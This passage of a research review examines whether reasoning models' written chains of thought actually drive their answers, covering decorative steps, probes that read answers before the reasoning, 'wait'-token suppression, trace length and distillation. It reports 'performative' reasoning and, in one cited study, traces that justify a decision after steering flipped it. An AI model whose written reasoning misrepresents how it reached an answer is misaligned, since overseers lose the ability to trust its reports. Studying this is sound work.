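Let $s$ be the original sentence and $s'$ the altered one, $C$ the original earlier text and $C'$ the altered version, and $a$ the reference answer. The score is

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(a \mid C, s) - P(a \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(a \mid C', s) - P(a \mid C', s')\big|\Big).$$

The difference with $C$ shows whether the model's answer depends on the sentence when the earlier text is intact. The difference with $C'$ shows whether the sentence can lead the model to its answer when the earlier text is faulty. Because the formula uses absolute values, a sentence that pushes the model away from its answer counts as much as one that supports it.

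The table applies the formula to three sentences, with invented probabilities. The recount is an addition to the original trace.

| Sentence | Earlier text intact: original / altered sentence | Earlier text altered: original / altered sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "41 − 8 = 33" | 0.95 / 0.35 | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "Recount: 25 + 16 − 8 = 33" | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.31 |
| "the method also gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4" | 0.950 / 0.948 | 0.100 / 0.096 | 0.003 |

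The recount has almost no effect when the earlier text is right, but it can still lead to the right answer when that text is wrong. The trial on the smaller range has almost no effect in either case. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less *decorative*.

### How many steps are decorative?

The group tested eleven open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score. Steps with a large effect were rare. On AIME problems, only 6.4% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's steps scored above 0.3.

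Most decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, the model found that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches, then wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and worked out the same length to seven decimal places. Every step of that check scored below 0.005.

Models also failed to use checks that could have helped them. When the researchers put errors into the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, the model sometimes still gave a wrong answer. Steering its activations recovered the right answer in up to 51% of these failures, so the check contained information that the model could have used.

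The score can underrate early steps because it measures the model's answer immediately after each step. A line near the start that defines a variable may be essential to everything that follows, but it gets a low score because a model forced to answer at that point will probably fail with or without it. This may be one reason later steps scored higher on average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "greedy" and can miss some causal pathways.

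Removing steps from finished traces avoids part of this problem. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps on MATH and asked for the answer again, accuracy stayed close to the original. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead. But reading a shortened trace is easier for a model than writing one, since the remaining steps may already contain the result.

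Training on shortened traces is a stricter test. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces, each with its lowest-scoring half removed. The model's accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its traces shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, a cut of one third, although the paper describes it as 66%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, traces shrank by a fifth and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. Much of what the model had been writing was evidently unnecessary, at least on problems it mostly solved anyway.

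### Answers that precede the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, take a different approach. They cut traces at many points and predict the model's final choice from each partial trace in three ways:

- A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicts the choice.
- The model itself has to answer at once, without writing the rest of its trace.
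- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial trace and names the choice that the text points to, or none.

The main models were R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The tests were MMLU-Redux and the harder GPQA Diamond. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and mostly tests recall.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers accurately matched the final choice from the beginning, while the reader could not identify it until much later. On GPQA, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarize this with a performativity rate, the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and the reader's accuracy over the course of a trace. A rate of zero means both improve at the same pace. For R1, the rate was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on MMLU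 and 0.227 on GPQA, so some of the gap between probe and reader remained on hard questions.

The reader's delay on MMLU is partly due to its instructions not to name a choice when in doubt. The forced answers don't have this problem. Without the rest of its trace, R1 usually gives the same answer on MMLU but often gives a different one on GPQA. On GPQA, then, either the remaining text or the extra computation involved in writing it must contribute to the answer.

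Evidence on whether smaller models rely more on their traces is mixed. For R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student, the probe started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may need to reason through questions that a large one can answer from memory. On MATH, however, larger models tended to have fewer decorative steps, as measured by the True Thinking Score. The two results come from different models, tests and measures, so neither supports a general rule about size.

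Early decisions also occur outside multiple-choice tests. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. When they pushed the model's activations toward the opposite decision, its behavior flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. After a flip, the written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of arguing against it.

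However, a successful probe may be detecting the next word instead of a decision, because a model that is about to write the name of an option must represent that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using Qwen3.5-4B on a synthetic task. They trained two probes on the model's activations just before it first named a wrong option. One identified the option it was about to name in 96.6% of cases. The other identified the final answer in only 22.1%, compared with 18.6% by chance.

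Their follow-up on MMLU gave the opposite result and supports Boppana and colleagues. A similar probe on Qwen3-8B could read the final answer more easily than the next option, and could read that answer before the trace had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the right answer 11.5%, so it was not simply solving the questions itself. The model therefore seems to form answers early on MMLU, although a model can lean strongly toward an answer and still change it later.

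### Visible changes of mind

One of R1's traces shows such a change. Asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, R1 at first favored the answer correct for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. In a trace about the term "New World Order", by contrast, the probe's confidence was over 90% from the start, yet R1 went through all four options three times.

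Boppana and colleagues asked which case is typical. They separated out the MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90% (215 of R1's 522). In these R1 traces, 2.0% of steps contained a visible change of mind, such as backtracking or a sudden realization, compared with 4.5% in the others. The figures for gpt-oss-120b were 5.3% and 9.6%. Changes of mind are thus about twice as common when the model is less certain, which is evidence that they often reflect real doubt. But the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence is too strong.

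Timing provides less support. If a written change of mind expresses an internal one, the two should occur close together. The researchers looked for shifts of at least 20% in the probe's confidence within ten steps of a written change of mind. For R1 on MMLU, written changes of mind were twice as common after such a shift as otherwise, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA. The results also changed substantially with the window size and the threshold.

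Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, planted arithmetic errors rather than using probes. They gave an RL-trained version of the open model OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions with and without an error. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of cases with an error and 25.4% of cases without one. The word is therefore some evidence of an error, but weak evidence when errors are rare. If one solution in ten contained an error, only about a quarter of these "waits" would follow one.

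### Suppressing "wait"

According to *Oops, Wait* (2026), a model that writes "wait" before a jump in the probability of the answer is extending or reconsidering its reasoning, while one that writes it after the jump is usually double-checking or summarizing. If many "waits" come after the jump, a model should perform almost as well without them.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this with a method called NoWait. They listed 17 words that often accompany reflection, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "check". As the model wrote, they lowered the scores of these words and their variants so far that it would almost never choose them. The table shows the effect on three models trained with RL, averaged over five runs.

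| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Tokens saved | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3 → 71.3 | 16% | 66.7 → 68.0 | 31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0 → 69.3 | 26% | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3 → 83.3 | 16% | 66.7 → 64.4 | 14% |

None of the accuracy changes is much larger than one problem out of 30, so there is no clear gain or loss. The paper's headline token reductions of 27% to 51% are higher because they include image and video tasks. Some of those reductions came with lower accuracy. On one image test, Kimi-VL wrote 60% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

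The ban hurt distilled models more. Three distilled Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, lost over 5 points on AIME 2024 and over 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on these words because they learned the structure of their reasoning from traces that contained them. That is plausible, but the RL-trained model had 32 billion parameters, so size could also explain the difference. The result is compatible with the Berkeley finding that students can learn without cue words, because those students were trained on traces without the words, whereas NoWait removes them from models that have learned to use them.

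Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked a longer list of words in two models distilled from R1. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose slightly on AIME 2024, from 21.6% to 23.4%, and fell on GSM8K from 91.2% to 89.5%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 15.1% to 10.1% on AIME. However, they limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which favors anything that shortens a trace. The limit probably cut off many traces, since other tests put the smaller model at almost 29% on AIME without any ban.

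Both groups found that models continued to check their work without the banned words. In one example from the two Kyoto students, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer. A model that can do without "wait" may therefore still need reflection. NoWait also bans ordinary words such as "but", "now" and "any", so a loss of accuracy could have causes other than lost reflection. *ReflCtrl* (2025) tested the effect of reflection more directly, by reducing it through the model's activations. This cut QwQ-32B's token use by 21% to 32% and lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point on two easy mathematics tests.

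### What single-step tests can miss

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the steps in traces on MATH-500 were dispensable when deleted one at a time. That doesn't mean that all of them could be deleted together. If two steps establish the same result, deleting either one changes nothing, so both look dispensable even if the answer depends on keeping one of them.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) partly answers this objection. A trace with $k$ equally good routes to the answer should still depend on roughly one step in $k$. For a MiniMax model, deleting a step changed the answer 37% of the time, which suggests about three routes. A rate of 2% would require about 50 routes, which is hard to believe. So redundancy can explain moderate rates of dependence, but not rates near zero like the one the paper found for a Grok-4 reasoning model. The argument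 assumes that the model doesn't fill in gaps in its trace.

The two papers differ greatly on R1. One found that over 90% of its reasoning steps were dispensable on MATH-500, and the other found that 91% were necessary on GSM8K. Harder problems can't explain the second result, because GSM8K is the easier test. The papers may have divided the traces differently or obtained the answers in different ways.

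Evidence that models rely more on their traces for harder problems is also mixed. The contrast between MMLU and GPQA supports it, but in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* the few critical steps appeared at intermediate difficulty and were not concentrated in the hardest problems. *Drop the Act* (2026), which trains models to avoid performative reasoning, found it at a rate of 0.6% on GSM8K, 26.7% on programming and 52.7% on tool use before that training. The rate on MMLU-Redux was 1.6%, although Boppana and colleagues found that larger models' reasoning on the same test was highly performative. The type of task and the method of measurement seem to matter at least as much as difficulty.

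A check can also be useful even if it rarely changes the answer. If it catches an error in 2 traces out of 100, it will look decorative in the other 98, but a model that never makes it will lose 2 percentage points of accuracy. The True Thinking Score allows for this by also testing each step after faulty text. But it creates that text by altering the numbers in every earlier step, which is much stranger than a single slip, and a model may respond differently to it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) changes some of the model's parameters instead of the text, then measures how the model's confidence in the answer changes.

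Some effects of written reasoning may not come from any single step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates the value of each point in a response by having the model continue from there many times and counting how often it succeeds. The value was high from the first step onward in 24% of responses with the thinking mode off and 61% with it on. No individual step in these responses makes much difference, because the model would probably have succeeded by another route. But the value at the first step already includes the benefit of the thinking still to come, and the model was much more likely to start from a high value when it could write a long trace.

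## Do longer traces give better answers?

OpenAI found that o1 became more accurate when it spent more time on each answer. The claim that longer traces are better could mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence. It could mean that models that write more score higher than models that write less, that a given model scores higher when it writes more, or that, among one model's attempts at the same question, the longer ones are right more often.

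The effect of trace length is hard to isolate because models write longer traces and make more mistakes on hard questions. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

### Comparing models

In broad comparisons, models that write more score higher. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a Microsoft study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, calendar planning and mazes. On AIME 2025, the five reasoning models scored between 44.7% and 78.0%, and the four ordinary ones between 2.7% and 26.7%. But the two groups also differ in their training, so length may not be the cause.

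Among the reasoning models, those that wrote longer traces were not consistently more accurate. R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other on AIME 2025, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens. Trace length also did not always increase with difficulty. In calendar planning, models wrote more as the constraints tightened, and their accuracy held up fairly well. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points, their token use levelled off at about the sixth of eight difficulty levels while accuracy fell quickly.

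These models are old by now, but a test of ten newer ones found a pattern even less favorable to longer traces. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the number of reasoning tokens per round varied 16-fold between models, and the models that used more tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.70). This may be because weaker models find the tasks harder and so reason more. In support of this explanation, when the researchers raised each model's reasoning effort from low to high, five of the ten improved significantly, four stayed about the same and only one got worse.

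### Making one model think more

Effort settings make it easy to test whether a current model benefits from more thinking. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), an agent's success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort. The maximum setting used another 0.8 million tokens with no measurable gain. Even between low and high effort, 69% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change.

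Whether longer traces help depends on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only model that got worse in *CLASHarness*, falling from 13.5% to 3.0%. It repeated its reasoning in loops and hit the 20-step limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds. In *CaveBench* (2026), which asks about physical mechanisms shown in images, high effort raised one model, Sol, from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered a Gemini model from 15.5% to 8.0%. Gains can also level off as effort increases. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that moving GPT-5.2 from medium to its highest effort raised its score by 1.5 points on one knowledge test and lowered it by 0.5 on a programming test, a loss small enough to be noise.

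More effort can raise a model's total score while causing it to fail some questions it had solved before. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that the model Inkling gained 16 questions overall when its effort went from low to medium, but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort. Some losses of this kind would occur even between two runs at the same setting, and the paper acknowledges that no single run is conclusive.

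In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) forced models from 2024 and early 2025 to continue after they had finished, which is different from choosing a higher setting. They took solutions to 90 AIME problems, removed the final answer, and added "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever had the higher probability under the model. They repeated this 40 times. QwQ and the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 lost accuracy steadily. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models distilled from R1 and LIMO improved at first and then fluctuated.

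No model corrected its wrong answers more than 10% of the time, and the two whose accuracy fell changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter students kept their wrong answers at least 70% of the time. QwQ kept only 32% of its wrong answers, so most of its changes to them must have produced another wrong answer or none.

*Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite, making models write less. It added an instruction to check whether the question lacked any information and, if nothing was missing, to answer with as few tokens as possible. On MATH-500, four reasoning models then wrote 25% to 38% less, while their accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.2 points. On GSM8K-Zero, a set of questions that already contain their answers, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's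 accuracy rose from 72.9% to 89.6%. Much of the text that models usually write on these easy tests therefore did not improve their accuracy, and some of it reduced it.

Peng and colleagues blame self-doubt, meaning repeated checking of something already correct. A language model acting as judge found it in 62% of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's MATH-500 responses without the new instruction and 38% with it. On GSM8K, however, self-doubt rose from 6% to 17% while accuracy improved by a point. The instruction also does two things at once, so the experiment can't show that less self-doubt caused the improvements.

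### Comparing attempts at the same question

Comparing several solutions to the same question controls for its difficulty. Zeng and colleagues sampled five solutions per question from six models on four tests and sorted them by length. The longest solutions were about twice as long as the shortest but not consistently more accurate, and on harder tests they were sometimes less accurate. When a model produced both correct and incorrect solutions to a question, the correct ones were shorter on average, for every model and test.

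The difference is real but doesn't help much in choosing an answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 90 AIME problems. A vote between two attempts can't do better than picking one of them, so the first column serves as the ordinary score.

| Model | Ordinary score | Shorter of 2 attempts | Shortest of 16 | Most common answer of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | 59.8 | 62.2 | 62.0 | 72.9 |
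| R1-Distill-14B | 58.9 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 71.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 24.0 | 27.6 | 26.2 | 40.0 |
| QwQ | 41.8 | 40.2 | 40.9 | 51.3 |
| LIMO | 56.7 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 68.9 |

Taking the shorter of two attempts helped four of the five models by 1.6 to 4.2 points and slightly hurt QwQ. Taking the shortest of 16 was hardly any better, while a majority vote added at least 9.5 points. Zeng and colleagues also combined the two ideas by scoring each answer as

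$$s = \frac{c}{\log l},$$

where $c$ is the number of attempts that gave the answer and $l$ is their average length. They describe the improvement over ordinary voting as significant, but on AIME with 16 attempts it ranged from −0.4 to +2.2 points, or at most two problems.

Newer models show the same weak tendency for shorter attempts to be right more often. *Concise-9B* (2026) compared attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same hard problem, each limited to 64,000 tokens. In 387 pairs where one attempt was right and the other wrong, the shorter one was right 60% of the time. On another set of problems the figure was 54%, which is compatible with chance. But *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that on questions a model solves only some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of its right answers, and lower for both shorter and longer attempts.

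Mixing questions of different difficulty makes the link between trace length and accuracy look much stronger. When *How Much Thinking is Enough?* sorted R1's MATH-500 traces into ten groups by length, accuracy peaked at 93.3% in a group of fairly short traces and was 44.4% in the longest group. Hard questions probably account for much of that drop, although QwQ and Qwen3 showed almost no decline on the same test.

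A model can benefit from more thinking even if its longer attempts are worse, because a long trace is often a sign that the attempt started badly. Cutting that attempt short would not fix it. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 attempts per problem, again found that the longer ones were less often right, and then had the model continue from attempts cut off at various points. The more of a poor attempt the model continued from, the less likely it was to recover.

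A larger token budget can still help, because it lets a model that is having trouble with a problem finish its attempt. Qwen3.5-9B kept improving on hard problems as its budget grew past 32,000 tokens, even though its long traces were less reliable than its short ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models would score higher if every trace ended at its first correct answer, but stopping there requires already knowing the answer.

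### Does imitation teach a model when to think longer?

A model that used length well would write little on easy questions and more on hard ones. *S1-Bench* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 422 easy questions in English and Chinese, all of which four ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples. On these questions, 28 reasoning models from early 2025 wrote an average of 650 tokens, 15.5 times as many as the ordinary models' 42. The reasoning models needed similar numbers of tokens to reach a first correct solution and differed mainly in how many times they then solved the question again.

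The extra text could not raise a score that was already perfect, and some small models that produced it made errors. R1 answered every question correctly, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 81.5% and answered only 54.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts. Small size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen3-1.7B scored 98.1% with its reasoning mode off and 99.3% with it on.

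The models with the longest outputs were often those trained on the fewest examples. s1.1-32B, trained on 1,000 traces, averaged 998 tokens, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on 800,000 examples, averaged 430. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a small training set leads to superficial imitation. The content of the training sets could also explain the gap, since s1's emphasized hard questions and long traces, while DeepSeek's also covered tasks such as writing.

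Many models opened by remarking that a question was easy, yet 21 of the 28 wrote more than their own average after such a remark. This comparison exaggerates the apparent failure to act on a correct judgment, because the remarks were most common on reasoning questions, which drew the longest responses anyway.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, used human response times to estimate how much thinking a question requires. Their tasks included arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgments about causes. For each model, they correlated the log of its token count on each question with the log of people's response time. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its six distilled students, and 0.53 for six ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families. They conclude that the students copied the length of R1's traces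 without learning when to write long ones, and that human-like use of effort comes from RL rather than imitation.

Several features of the comparison weaken that conclusion. R1 has 671 billion parameters and its largest student has 70 billion, so the gap between teacher and students could be due to size. The comparison with instruction-tuned models, which the paper treats as the students before distillation, avoids this problem. But DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the Llama base model, not the instruction-tuned version, so for that student at least, the drop combines the effects of distillation and a different starting point. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, reached 0.56, close to R1, which makes it doubtful that the pattern depends on RL for reasoning.

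Hu and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, which may also have weakened the correlation with human times. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided this setting in *Through the Valley* because it often makes models with long traces repeat themselves. A few such loops on easy questions would be enough to weaken the correlation.

The paper's other headline result is a "Linear Inflation Law", according to which students inflate the ordinary models' output by a fixed factor of 2.44 regardless of difficulty. The factor is actually the slope of a line fitted to tokens per correct answer, with one average for each model. Such averages can't show what happens from question to question. If a student did write 2.44 times as much as its counterpart on every question, its token count $C_i$ would change only by a constant on the logarithmic scale:

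$$\log(2.44\,C_i) = \log 2.44 + \log C_i.$$

Adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, so under a fixed multiplier the students' correlation would have matched their counterparts' 0.53. It dropped to 0.34, which is evidence against a fixed multiplier.

The students' weaker resemblance to people did not make them worse at the tasks. They averaged 90.0% correct, compared with 85.7% for the instruction-tuned models. The resemblance also varies with the task. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 in five reasoning models on H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Hu and colleagues left out.

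Students learn to adjust the length of their traces roughly. All the models that Zeng and colleagues tested, including the distilled ones, wrote much more on AIME than on MATH. Some evidence suggests that students adjust length less well than their teacher from one question to the next, but the comparison involves too many differences to isolate imitation as the cause.

### Why small students can get worse

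Fine-tuning small models on long traces can lower their accuracy. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 8,000 to 220,000 correct mathematics traces from R1. After 8,000 traces, accuracy was usually lower than before training. Gemma-3-1B's accuracy fell to about a quarter of its original level, and even Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 50% to 45%.

Performance recovered with more training traces, and it recovered faster in larger models. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting level after 16,000 traces and reached 66% after 32,000. Two of the smallest models never fully recovered. After all 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B was at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B was at 15%, down from 24%.

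The student models began to produce reflection long before they benefited from it. In the Qwen models, the share of responses containing reflection rose from under 5% to about 75% after training on the first 8,000 traces. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, responses with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without. With further training, the responses became shorter and more accurate.

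The proposed explanation is that longer responses give errors more chances to accumulate, as in Wolf and colleagues' formula, where the chance of a fully correct solution shrinks with every step. To test this without difficult mathematics, Luo and colleagues used 400 random arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations each. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30%, while its average response grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens. In the paper's example, a smaller student model repeatedly restates equations and writes "wait", but makes similar mistakes each time.

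This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the same training could have caused both the length and the errors. The explanation also assumes that every step matters, but a failed check can leave a right answer in place. Batch size also varied with the amount of data. The group used batches of 8 for the 8,000 traces and 128 for the largest sets, with the same learning rate, which makes the small runs noisier. Other small sets have helped models of similar size. In the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, s1.1-7B, trained on only 1,000 traces, scored higher on AIME than the ordinary Qwen model.

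The damage can carry over into later training. When Luo and colleagues applied RL to three small Qwen models, those first trained on 8,000 traces performed worse than those that had skipped imitation. Starting from 128,000 traces gave the best results.

Some long traces never reach an answer. In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show a distilled model that repeats half a sentence about circular arrangements until it runs out of space, and another that keeps proposing alternatives to a simple request. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Sky-T1, a dataset of traces distilled from QwQ. Its score for following English instructions fell from 76.2% to 31.6%, and its MATH score fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. Training the same model instead on traces they built with ordinary models and tree search raised the scores to 76.6% and 51.4%.

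Yin and colleagues' measurements suggest that the missing answers come mainly from a stage after distillation, although the group attributes them to distillation itself. The table shows the percentage of responses without a final answer for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the group's own traces. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

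| Training | MATH | AIME | Planning | English instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.4 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 31.8 | 55.0 | 93.6 | 90.9 |
| SFT, then DPO with all the group's fixes | 5.8 | 38.3 | 10.2 | 1.9 |

Models trained only by imitation left few responses unfinished outside AIME. The fixes for unfinished responses included using shorter preferred responses and keeping the SFT loss during DPO. The paper doesn't report how often the models trained on QwQ's outputs failed to finish, so it doesn't show how much of their decline came from unfinished responses.

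### Errors that add up and errors that grow

A student model may also have to continue for longer than any trace it was trained on. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, study this case mathematically using linear regression, the task of finding the weights that best predict outputs from inputs. The teacher solves it by gradient descent, a series of small corrections to an estimate, and each trace records $K$ of these steps. A simple attention model learns to predict the next step, then applies what it has learned repeatedly to its own estimates, past step $K$.

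In any one direction, the estimate $z_t$ changes according to

$$z_{t+1} = r z_t + b,$$

where $b$ is the information added from the problem at each step, and $r$ determines how much of the previous estimate carries over. Suppose $b$ is 0.1 and the right value is 1. A student that has learned the correct rule might have an $r$ of 0.9. The table shows how its estimate develops from zero, next to those of two students with a wrong $r$.

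| | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $r = 0.9$ (correct rule) | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| $r = 1$ | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| $r = 1.1$ | 1.6 | 116 |

When $r = 1$, the error added at each step remains, and the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. Takanami and Pehlevan call this *accumulation*. They use *amplification* for the case where $r$ is above 1, in which each step enlarges the existing error and the error grows exponentially. After ten steps, the faulty students still look reasonable, and one happens to be exactly right, so a test limited to short traces could miss both faults.

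Whether the student learns the correct rule depends on how many teacher steps it has seen in total. With $M$ training problems and $D$ weights to find, the relevant quantity is

$$\varphi = \frac{M(K-1)}{D}.$$

If each problem has more examples than weights, the student recovers gradient descent once $\varphi$ exceeds 1. For 100 weights, that takes just over 100 two-step traces or just over 10 eleven-step traces. With fewer examples per problem, the student needs more training. As $\varphi$ rises, its errors first accumulate, then amplify, then stay within limits, and finally it learns the correct rule. Adding traces can therefore make long runs worse at first.

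This resembles the drop and recovery that Luo and colleagues observed, and Takanami and Pehlevan found a similar pattern in small attention models with fewer simplifications. But Takanami and Pehlevan's teacher never makes a mistake, and their student receives only its current estimate, so it can't return to an earlier step as a reasoning model can. In their terms, a useful reflection would pull a wrong estimate back towards the right value, as an $r$ below 1 does. Luo and colleagues measured only final accuracy and length, which can't distinguish accumulation from amplification. A test that could would insert an error into a student's trace and measure how far the later steps drift from the correct values.

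## Does reflection come from pre-training, imitation or reinforcement learning?

R1-Zero reflected more often as DeepSeek trained it by RL alone. In the best-known example, the "aha moment", the model stops partway through a solution to reconsider it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek presented this moment as the "emergence" of the model's ability to reconsider its output. DeepSeek also credited RL with producing reflection and similar behaviors, a claim that *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) quotes and disputes.

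Later experiments suggest that RL contributes less to reflection than previously thought. Partly pre-trained models can already correct some planted errors when prompted with "Wait". Models that write "wait" unprompted usually learned to do so from reasoning traces in their training data. RL can then make them do it more or less often, and perhaps at better moments.

### Reflection before RL

The most direct way to test whether reflection comes from pre-training is to look for it in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model (pre-trained, with no further training) that R1-Zero started from. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that this model showed a fair amount of self-reflection on 500 MATH questions, including words such as "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, so reinforcement learning increased a behavior that already existed. R1-Zero's reflections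 did not necessarily come with higher accuracy.

Attempts to reproduce R1-Zero support the same conclusion. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes one attempt in which reflection appeared at epoch 0, before RL had changed the model. In another, the model showed complex self-correction without the human-sounding "Wait, wait", so the wording and the behavior can evidently occur separately.

The starting point matters because RL can only strengthen what a model sometimes does. Suppose a base model reflects in 0.6% of its responses. The chance that at least one of GRPO's 16 attempts at a problem contains a reflection is then

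$$1 - 0.994^{16} \approx 9\%,$$

and RL will favor the reflection only if that attempt also does better than the others. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that different base models developed in distinct ways under RL, and that training failed when the problems did not match what the base model could explore.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) links successful self-improvement to four behaviors: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* cites these behaviors as one possible reason Qwen models often do well, and notes that the Qwen2.5-32B base model can already show them.

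### The origin of "wait"

Kou and colleagues tracked the use of "wait" across the training histories of open models by sampling responses to MATH-500 problems. They counted a model as using "wait" if the word appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

| Training | Models that use "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RL on a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
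| fine-tuning on traces, base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| further training of a base model with the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| RL on a model with the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

RL raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 points in the first group, almost always without introducing the word "wait". Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, but it wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openers such as "hmm" and "let me check" did not replace it. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that RL mostly improved first answers.

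The accuracy gains come partly from formatting. Qwen2.5-32B, the model Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained from, does badly with the prompt Kou and colleagues used, but *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* reports that it scored 70.1% on the same test with no template.

The one exception was an RL run on Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model had learned the word from reasoning data in pre-training but rarely used it before RL. The 14-billion-parameter base model, trained with the same recipe, stayed below their threshold.

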